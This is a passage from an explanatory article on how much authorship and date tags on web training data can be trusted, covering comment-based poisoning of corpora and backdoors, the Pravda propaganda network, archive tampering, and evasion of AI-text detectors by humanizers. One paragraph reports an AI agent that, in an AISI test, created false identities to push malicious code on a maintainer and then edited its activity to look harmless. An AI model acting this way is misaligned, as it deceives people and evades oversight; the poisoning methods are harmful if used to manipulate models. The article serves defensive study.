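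Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that trusted editors could correct it first. They estimate that editors undo half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. They do not report whether Wikimedia adopted either suggestion. They have no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to undo changes.

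### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. An attacker could plant text on far more sites by leaving comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would end up in a corpus. The researchers looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced the ones they found with their own text, and ran the pages through the software used for Dolma 3. The table applies their results to a million crawled pages.

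| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the extracted pages, so the chance that one attempt succeeds is

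0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need on average about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attempts are on randomly chosen pages, and only about 6,500 of those would carry comments.

Other assumptions behind the estimate also favor the attacker. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that visitors could use without an account. If the attacker could comment only on those pages, the chance would fall to about 0.03%, and planting 250 documents would take over 800,000 random attempts. The calculation also assumes that no spam filter or moderator removes the comment and that the crawler visits the page while the comment is there. Graf and colleagues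 posted nothing on real sites, but they confirmed on private copies of WordPress, a common publishing system, that new comments appear in the extracted text. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

The comment's content made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. The filters evaluate the whole page, and a comment of about 38 words is a small part of it. Removing duplicate documents did not help screen out the comments, presumably because each one was on a different page.

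Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But 0.13% is an upper bound, which an attacker would reach only by commenting on every page that has comments.

If the labeling program tags whole documents, a comment gets the same authorship tag as the page it appears on, so a machine-written comment below a journalist's article is tagged as human. The attacker doesn't need to invent a byline, and a detector that scores the whole page would probably not flag 38 machine-written words after 1,000 human-written ones. The comment also gets the article's date, which may be years earlier than its own.

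The false-human share, ε, is a poor measure of this kind of contamination, because it counts whole documents and a person wrote nearly all of this one. A developer would have to count machine-written tokens under the "human" tag instead. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate comments from the main text, and that developers should be more cautious with pages that have open comment forms. A developer could then tag the comments "unknown" and leave the article's tag alone. Nobody seems to have tried any of this on a tagged corpus.

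### Rewritten pages

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred documents. Passages of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, and in another attack an odd trigger word survived in 6.7%. But the claim that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop most backdoors that depend on a strange string, including the gibberish attack with 250 documents, but would leave most propaganda intact.

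Rewriting crawled pages by machine can create false tags without an attacker. If the pipeline keeps the original page's "human" tag, every rewritten document is labeled as human-written when a machine wrote it. A developer can avoid this by assigning tags after the rewriting or by recording that the document was rewritten.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on web pages, often without the site owner's direct approval. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and about 93% of the slots were empty. An advertisement loads only when a browser runs a script on the page, and Common Crawl's crawler stores the page's code without running scripts.

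A crawler that runs the ad scripts collects hardly any more advertising text. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most ad slots filled, but 76% held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself. In the cases they inspected, this text was either topic links generated by Google or stray program code, and none of it came from advertisers. They left out sponsored articles, which the site owner approves and publishes like any other article.

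### From the corpus to the model

Graf and colleagues then tested whether comments that reach the corpus affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, which consisted of short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then tested each model on pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded which statement the model gave a higher probability. Models trained without poison gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's company in 51–57% of cases. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example conversations.

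| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger dose shifted every model by about the same amount, and the smaller dose had more effect on larger models. Tuning removed most of the larger dose's effect in every model, but it removed most of the smaller dose's effect only in the two largest. These results are for conversations with user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily detect. Exchanges without labels worked about as well before tuning, but had almost no effect on the two largest models afterward.

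Tuning may not solve the problem for large models. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar bias survived tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the outcome may depend on how the developer tunes the model.

The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the smaller dose of 0.001% would be 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the corpus, which would take about 8 million attempts at a success rate of 0.13%. It is also uncertain whether 250 comments would be enough to plant a backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens, more than 30 times the length of one of these comments.

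### The Pravda network

An attacker can also build whole websites. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The developers of the TildeOpen model exclude the network's domains from their data.

Many observers think its main audience is language models. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls the practice "LLM grooming", though its account in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

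It's also unclear how many of the pages would get a false authorship tag. Meduza (2025) reports that the network writes nothing of its own and republishes other pro-Kremlin sources, including state media. If a journalist wrote the original, a "human" tag on the copy would be true, but a tag naming the Pravda site as the author would be false. If the network had used a machine to translate or rewrite the article, the "human" tag would be false too.

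There is good evidence that the pages reach Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, counted 37 archived pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The evidence that the pages pass a developer's filters is much weaker. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi matched a list of 306 domains against Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company Nvidia, and found 21,998 documents in its high-quality part. But he estimates that only 2.68% of the Pravda-related documents he identified were hardcore propaganda. The most common languages in his Common Crawl count were Ukrainian and Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so some of his matches may be ordinary journalism.

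To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could produce the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so this couldn't be a test of Pravda itself. DFRLab used older propaganda instead:

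- The model reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of sites that spread Chinese state media. Those pages load their text with a script, as advertisements do, so the archived copies were empty. The sites also carried press releases in plain code, and the model completed one of those almost exactly.

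A model can learn from a document without being able to recite it, so the failures don't prove that the text was missing from the training data. The successes are more informative, but the model may also have seen the RT article on other sites.

Chatbot answers are harder to interpret, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard's methods. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times in two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, nearly always in reply to questions so specific that few reliable sources covered them. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were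 filling gaps in the available information and had not been groomed.

That explanation doesn't rule out an attack on training data, which would also work best on subjects with few genuine pages. But the study can't show whether the chatbots had learned anything from Pravda, since a web search could account for all 34 answers. The network's claims may also spread through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources.

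The best evidence that propaganda on the web changes models is about ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora. According to Li and colleagues' summary, further pretraining on this material made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. State media in the training data could explain this difference, but so could other causes. The study is about who controls the media, so its findings would apply even if every article had a correct authorship tag.

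### People who don't exist

Invented bylines are a more direct case of false human attribution. In November 2023, the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not seem to exist, with portraits for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher said a contractor had supplied the reviews and assured it that people wrote them under pen names. So the false names are better established than the claim that a machine wrote the reviews. A pipeline that accepts bylines would tag such reviews "human" whether or not a person wrote them, but nobody seems to have traced them into a training corpus.

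AI agents can also invent people without being asked to. The *Incident Report* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

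AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone and reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Still, a labeling program that treats discussions between programmers as human conversation would mislabel the agent's text, and the false identities on the page would seem to confirm one another. We know that the agent published the text, but there is no evidence that a crawler copied it before AISI and GitHub worked together to remove it.

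## Is text dated before 2022 guaranteed to be human?

No. If an independent crawler or archive saved a page before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a person probably wrote it, although translation programs and other software were already producing a lot of text. If the only evidence of a page's age is the date printed on it, the page could be new.

Developers value old text because so much new text comes from machines. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share was low before late 2022, and its growth is speeding up.

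People often compare old text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel was slightly radioactive, which made it unsuitable for the most sensitive radiation detectors, so scientists used metal salvaged from sunken ships. However, according to Lab News' *Epochs of contamination*, modern steelmaking produces clean metal again, while the human-written share of the web is still shrinking. A specialised laboratory can measure the contamination in a piece of steel, but a developer who wants old text has to rely on records of its age.

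### Three dates

A web page's publisher chooses its stated date and can put "2018" above an article written this morning. Finding a page in 2026 with a stated date of 2019 therefore proves only that the page existed in 2026.

The first-seen date is when an independent crawler or archive first recorded the page. A copy from 2019 proves that its text existed in 2019. If the publisher later rewrites the page at the same address, the new wording gets its own, later first-seen date.

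The last kind of date is the publication date of a text's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Writing a new text to fit an existing hash is practically impossible, so if a text's hash matches one printed in a 2019 newspaper, that exact text existed by then. An archivist can cover a whole crawl with one hash by hashing every page, listing the hashes and hashing the list. If someone later alters a stored page, its hash will no longer match the one in the list.

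The developer should check the hash against the raw page, before any software extracts the text, because removing a menu or changing one apostrophe produces a different hash. The hash also has to appear somewhere the publisher can't backdate it, since the publisher controls the dates on its own site.

Copies and hashes show the latest time at which someone could have written a text. Its contents can show the earliest, because a page that reports an event was presumably written after it:

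latest event mentioned ≤ date of writing ≤ earliest exact copy or hash

Checking a text for mentions of events after its stated date catches only careless forgers. A machine-written page about kettles, falsely dated 2018, doesn't need to mention anything that happened later. Even knowing exactly when a text was written doesn't establish who or what wrote it.

### How often stated dates mislead

Researchers who test forecasting systems on past questions need pages from before the answer was known, and they often rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 questions by searching for pages from before each question opened. A language model found information from after that date in 33% of 38,879 pages from Google. DuckDuckGo's filter did about as badly, at 35%. For questions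 opened in 2021 and 2022, the rate was 46–48%, probably because those pages had had more time to change.

A page can contain text newer than its date without anyone forging the date. One missile database first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept updating it through 2023. The text of a 2016 article had not changed, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a similar case, an article dated January 2024 with news of that October's Nobel Peace Prize.

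The searches were for particular topics, so the rates don't describe the web as a whole. El Lahib and colleagues also did not count deliberately backdated pages. But a developer who dates pages this way would make many errors even if nobody forged dates. If the developer applies one date to the whole page, the 2023 headline gets the 2016 article's date, as would a reader's comment.

Reputable publishers also change pages without changing the date. Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a New York Times article that the newspaper reworded without notice, leaving the original date in place. The change was discovered because the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, had kept earlier versions.

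### When there is no early copy

Suppose a developer finds a blog post dated 2018. Somebody re-registered the domain in 2024, and a crawler first captured the post in 2025. These facts prove only that the text existed by 2025.

The re-registration is suspicious because a new owner may have bought the expired domain for its reputation and filled it with machine text. But the original blogger may have let the registration lapse, bought the domain back and restored the old posts from a backup. The lack of an early copy doesn't show which happened, since crawlers miss many small blogs.

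How much the missing copy matters depends on c, the chance that a crawler would have saved a genuine post before November 2022. A post invented after that date can't have an earlier copy, so by Bayes' rule

odds of forgery with no early copy = prior odds / (1 − c)

If 5% of posts with this history are forged, and crawlers would have saved 60% of the genuine ones, the missing copy raises the probability of forgery from 5% to about 12%. If crawlers save only 10% of such blogs, the probability rises only to 5.5%. If they save 95%, as they might for a large news site, it rises to 51%. These numbers are invented, but all three probabilities are well above the 1% threshold in the earlier example of a strict "human" tag, so this post should get the tag "unknown".

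Older captures of the same domain could change that. If an archive has a 2019 copy with the same text, the text is at least that old. If the 2019 copy at the same address has different text, only that earlier version is. If the archive has forty of the blog's other posts from 2018 but not this one, c is higher than for a typical blog, so the post's absence is more suspicious.

A copy can also exist without being visible. In 2018, the Wayback Machine automatically hid a site's old pages if the live site disallowed the archive's crawler.

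### Can somebody alter the archive?

In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) changed how a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com looked to everyone who opened it in the Wayback Machine. The old page had used material from a second domain that no longer had an owner. They bought that domain, used it to replace pictures and text in the snapshot, and then switched the attack off. Most of their attacks changed what visitors saw but not the stored data. Most also required owning a particular domain, and the Internet Archive soon blocked many of the attacks.

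Publishers can set up their own pages so that the archived copies change later. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, planted scripts in test pages and had eight archives save them. When somebody opens the saved page, the script fetches new content from the live web or from a later capture in the same archive. This worked on every archive except Archive.Today, which removes scripts from the pages it saves. A publisher who planted such a script in 2019 could make the snapshot display a machine-written article today, under a 2019 capture date. Perma.cc, one of the eight archives, released several fixes after Kirchner and colleagues reported the problem.

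In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017), David Rosenthal advises relying on a page's stored source for anything important, not on how the page looks in a browser. He considers it extremely likely that the stored data match what the crawler collected at the time. A training pipeline that extracts text from Common Crawl's files already works from the source, so it is less likely to be misled than an auditor who checks a suspicious page by opening its snapshot.

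Kirchner and colleagues also found that a site can recognise an archive's crawler and send it content that ordinary readers never see. This makes the snapshot a poor record of what readers saw, but it doesn't help anyone backdate text, because anything the crawler captured in 2019 already existed then.

To change the stored data, an attacker would have to break into the archive. In October 2024, attackers broke into the Internet Archive, stole 31 million login records and defaced its home page. Copies in other archives help to detect tampering with archived pages. When an American television host said that hackers had added offensive posts to archived copies of her old blog, the Internet Archive found no sign of it. Journalists then found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and on Archive.Today, so a hacker would have had to break into all three archives to add them.

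### Machine text from before ChatGPT

Even a reliable first-seen date doesn't rule out a machine author. Free machine translation has been available online since 1997. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied sentences from Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, which yielded 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

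About 57% of those sentences belonged to groups that covered three or more languages. Translations that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality score, compared with 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests that machines produced the widely translated ones. Widely translated sentences were especially common in languages with little text online, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

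Thompson and colleagues don't give a machine-written share for any language. In the snapshots, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one translation, but those figures include originals and human translations. When they looked up a sample of widely translated English sentences, most came from low-quality articles that seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn advertising money. Labelling all pre-2022 text "human" would therefore cause fewer errors in English than in many smaller languages, where the false-human share, ε, could be very high.

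Programs also wrote text before 2022. Article spinners replace words in an existing article so that the copy looks new, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Estimates of how much machine-written text reached the web depend on detectors, which also flag some human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a low share before late 2022 after correcting for these errors, but a substantially higher share without the correction.

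In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 0–2.2% of papers each month before generative AI tools became popular, and 11.2% in March 2025. The early cases were most likely false alarms, though text spinners, grammar tools or translation software may explain some. A researcher who counts every early case as a false alarm is assuming that old text is human, so the result can't be used as evidence that old text is human.

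Old machine text is probably less harmful than new machine text when a user asks for superhuman work. A spun article or a 2019 machine translation rarely reaches a high standard, so asking for high-quality work should make a machine author less likely, except in fields such as chess. A crawl from 2019 also can't contain forgeries made later, unless the forger can break into the archive.

### Training only on old text

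A developer could leave out every page that has no copy from before November 2022, but the model would then know nothing about later events, software or research. Training on everything and telling the model to ignore recent knowledge is a poor substitute for leaving that knowledge out. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a measurement in which this instruction left a 52% gap.

Financial researchers train models on dated text to test forecasts without hindsight. The training data for the models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) came from old web snapshots, archived news and scientific papers. Later training on example conversations can introduce newer knowledge, so the researchers also screened those conversations for it. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter screen that kept only examples a language model judged "timeless".

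Two recent models use much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The table compares them with two modern models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Luo and colleagues measured the scores, which are percentages of correct answers.

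| Model | Text up to | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9 | 77.4 |

A 2022 cutoff would reduce a model's performance much less than these scores suggest. The historical models had to learn from scanned books and papers full of transcription errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as it did from human transcriptions of the same texts. The tests also favour modern prose. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Web text from before 2022 has neither problem, and there is far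 more of it than historical text.

Luo and colleagues checked for leaks with a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how improbable each model found a description of the event:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose around the cutoff for the historical models but stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern one. The researchers then asked the models to explain and date 1,744 of the events. The better-informed version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of the events before its cutoff right and 0.1% of the later ones. Because it recalls so few events even from its own period, it could still have trained on many later documents despite the low second figure.

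Some later text did leak into the training data of both models. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to library records that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, which let much later volumes through the filter. Talkie produced information about Roosevelt's New Deal and the United Nations, even though Levine and colleagues had filtered its data for anachronisms. They name wrong dates and modern introductions to old books as typical sources of leaks.

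Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI transcription systems tend to insert present-day facts into old texts. A book from 1890 can therefore contain machine-written passages if a language model transcribed it. Only a copy of the original scan protects against this.

A developer can benefit from old text without discarding recent text. They could tag pages with a verified pre-2022 copy as "human" and newer ones as "unknown", and the model would still learn about recent events from the second group. But every document tagged "human" would be old, so the model would never have seen that tag on a document about an event in 2026. If a user asked for human writing about such an event, the model might write like a person from 2021 or like the untraced pages of 2026. The historical models provide no evidence of which, because their developers did not use authorship tags.

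## Can AI-text detectors assign the tags?

Detectors can produce a usable first set of tags for undisguised machine text, but they are unreliable on machine text that someone has rewritten to look human. In recent tests, commercial detectors missed anywhere from almost none of this rewritten text to more than 98% of it. Developers will probably use detectors anyway, because a detector needs only the text, so it works on recent pages that have no early copy or record of origin. The researchers tested detectors on essays, reviews, news and scientific abstracts. None of them trained a language model on the resulting tags, so their results apply to a tagged corpus only by inference.

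### How detectors work

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from examples of human and machine writing. GPTZero is a commercial detector of this kind. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the detector's makers, describes a training database of about 28 million documents. Some came from public datasets, and the makers generated others with other companies' models. The detector estimates whether a document is human, AI or mixed, and also scores each sentence.

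A classifier can easily learn to recognise formatting or length instead of authorship. In one dataset that Adam and colleagues show, the human example is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine example has normal typography. A classifier trained on such data could learn to recognise the spacing. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), ChatGPT tends to write longer answers than people do, so a carelessly trained classifier tends to flag long human texts.

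Other detectors test how predictable a text is to a language model. DetectGPT, a well-known example from 2023, makes small changes to a passage and measures how far its probability falls:

score = log P(passage) − average of log P(altered passage)

A model tends to choose wording that it gives a higher probability than close alternatives, so the score is usually higher for machine text. The test works best with the model that wrote the passage, which an outsider may not have. A cruder test treats predictable text as machine text, but *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that text from modern models is less predictable than human text. *AdaDetectGPT* learns from examples how to use the probabilities instead of relying on them alone.

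Retrieval checks a suspicious text against a model's past outputs instead of analyzing its style. The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes. If the closest match is similar enough, the company concludes that its model wrote the text. Only the company can do this or add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's output.

### From error rates to false tags

Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to call it machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text.

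If π is the machine-written share of the corpus, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then the false-human share is

ε = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose a detector tags a million documents, 300,000 of them written by machines. It catches 95% of the machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It then tags 693,000 human documents and 15,000 machine-written ones as "human", so 2.1% of those tags are false.

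Now suppose a third of the machine documents have gone through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human. If the detector catches only 40% of those, it misses 60,000 humanized documents and 10,000 other machine documents, and the false-human share rises to 9.2%.

The false positive rate hardly affects this result, and for the "human" tag it matters far less than the miss rate. If the detector in the first example flagged 10% of human text instead of 1%, it would put 70,000 human documents in the "machine" pile, but ε would rise only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

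### Paraphrasing and the limit on detection

Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and tested five detectors on its output (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written text. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of passages by GPT-2 XL, a small older model, but only 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. OpenAI's own classifier caught 30% of passages by GPT-3.5 before paraphrasing and 15.6% afterwards. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

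They proposed retrieval as the defence. It searches a database of stored model outputs for one with a similar meaning, since a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning. With 15 million stored outputs, it caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, again at a 1% false positive rate. With one million stored outputs, it had caught 90.0% of the Wikipedia-style passages. The method needed passages of at least about 50 tokens, and with 20 it caught fewer than a quarter.

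Retrieval is hard to use on a crawl. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output would fill only 5 terabytes a month, but that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, a billion searches would take about 4,000 years, although better software and hardware would reduce this greatly. Every major provider would also have to allow the searches, which could expose what its users had asked for. Models that anyone can download and run leave no central record.

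Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues found in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that repeated paraphrasing reduced the retrieval detector's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrased passages preserved the content well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) therefore says it is unclear whether the detector failed on passages that kept their original meaning or on passages that had lost it.

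Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit for any detector that judges a text by its contents. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine writing. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of writing assign to any one set of texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Whatever set of texts a detector flags, the share of machine text in that set can exceed the share of human text by at most TV, so

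true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives the form in which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) and other reviews quote the result:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, and a detector that flags 1% of human text can catch at most 11% of machine text. In the million-document example, even the best such detector would leave 28% machine text among the documents tagged as human, barely less than the 30% in the untagged corpus. Sadasivan and colleagues present some evidence that TV shrinks as models improve, but nobody can measure it exactly for real text.

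In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that TV grows when the detector sees more text from the same source. Suppose a phrase appears on 50% of human pages and 60% of machine pages. One page is very weak evidence of who wrote it, since TV is 0.1. But if we count the phrase across 100 independent pages from one source, TV is about 0.7, and with 400 pages it is about 0.96. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate, unless human and machine writing are exactly the same.

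Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how the forger distributes the pages. The developer can pool plenty of text from a site with hundreds of pages by one model. But if a forger places single pages on unrelated sites, the developer has only one short sample from each, and pooling by site would mix each forgery with other people's genuine writing.

The limit is also less worrying for tags than for essays. If machine text had the same distribution as human text, falsely tagging it "human" would not change the tag's meaning, because P_machine and P_human in the mixture formula would be equal. The dangerous forgeries are pages that differ from human text in content, such as false claims about kettles, but not in the style that detectors have learned to recognise.

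### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Detectors can distinguish human from machine text almost perfectly when their developers know which models they face and nobody disguises the text. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 73,193 texts, made up of New York Times articles and counterparts written by six known models. Of the 11 teams, the best had an F1 score of 1.0000 for distinguishing human from machine text, and four others exceeded 0.99. Naming the model that wrote each text was harder. The best score was 0.9531 and the worst was 0.19. The teams trained their detectors on text from the same newspaper and the same six models, whereas a web crawl includes text from models that nobody has identified.

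The choice of threshold can matter as much as the method. The organisers' baseline, which asks a model to rewrite a passage and counts the changes, scored 0.53 with one threshold and about 0.84 with each of two others.

Commercial detectors also did well in an independent test on more varied text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and product reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector Pangram flagged no human passages and missed an average of 1.9% of the machine-written ones. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 1.4%. An open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold. The human passages came from public datasets, which companies also use to train detectors, so some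 of these detectors may have been trained on them.

Jabarian and Imas then put the machine passages through one commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Adam and colleagues, who work or have worked for GPTZero's maker, found the reverse. On 1,000 machine texts modified by nine humanizers and other paraphrasing methods, GPTZero caught 93.5%, compared with 57.3% for Originality and 49.7% for Pangram. They had trained GPTZero on output from humanizing services, which they list in the same appendix as the services used in the test, so the comparison may favour their product.

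The worst results are in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), which used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers had a language model polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then applied a humanizer that the other independent test had not used. Pangram missed 96.6–98.5% of the humanized texts, and GPTZero missed about 96%. A developer who treated a text as machine-written if either detector flagged it would still have caught at most about 7% of the texts based on recent abstracts.

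Different humanizers, text types and detector versions could all explain the disagreement. GPTZero's *AI Detection* criticizes researchers, with some justification, for often testing detectors without saying which version they used.

The table applies the measured rates to the million-document example. The rates from Adam and colleagues are averages over five kinds of English text, and the false positive rate is calculated from their accuracy and recall figures. The rates from Karr and colleagues are for abstracts from 2013–2015, before today's language models. Their rate for humanized text also covers abstracts that the model only polished.

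| Source of the rates | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain machine text missed | Humanized text missed | ε with no humanized text | ε with a third humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | none | 1% | 5% | 60% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1.9% | very little | 0.8% | about 1% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | about 50% | 0.6% | about 7% |
| Adam and colleagues | Pangram | under 0.1% | 6.2% | 50.3% | 2.6% | 8.2% |
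| Adam and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 2.6% | 98.5% | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15.7% | 96.0% | 6.3% | 15.4% |

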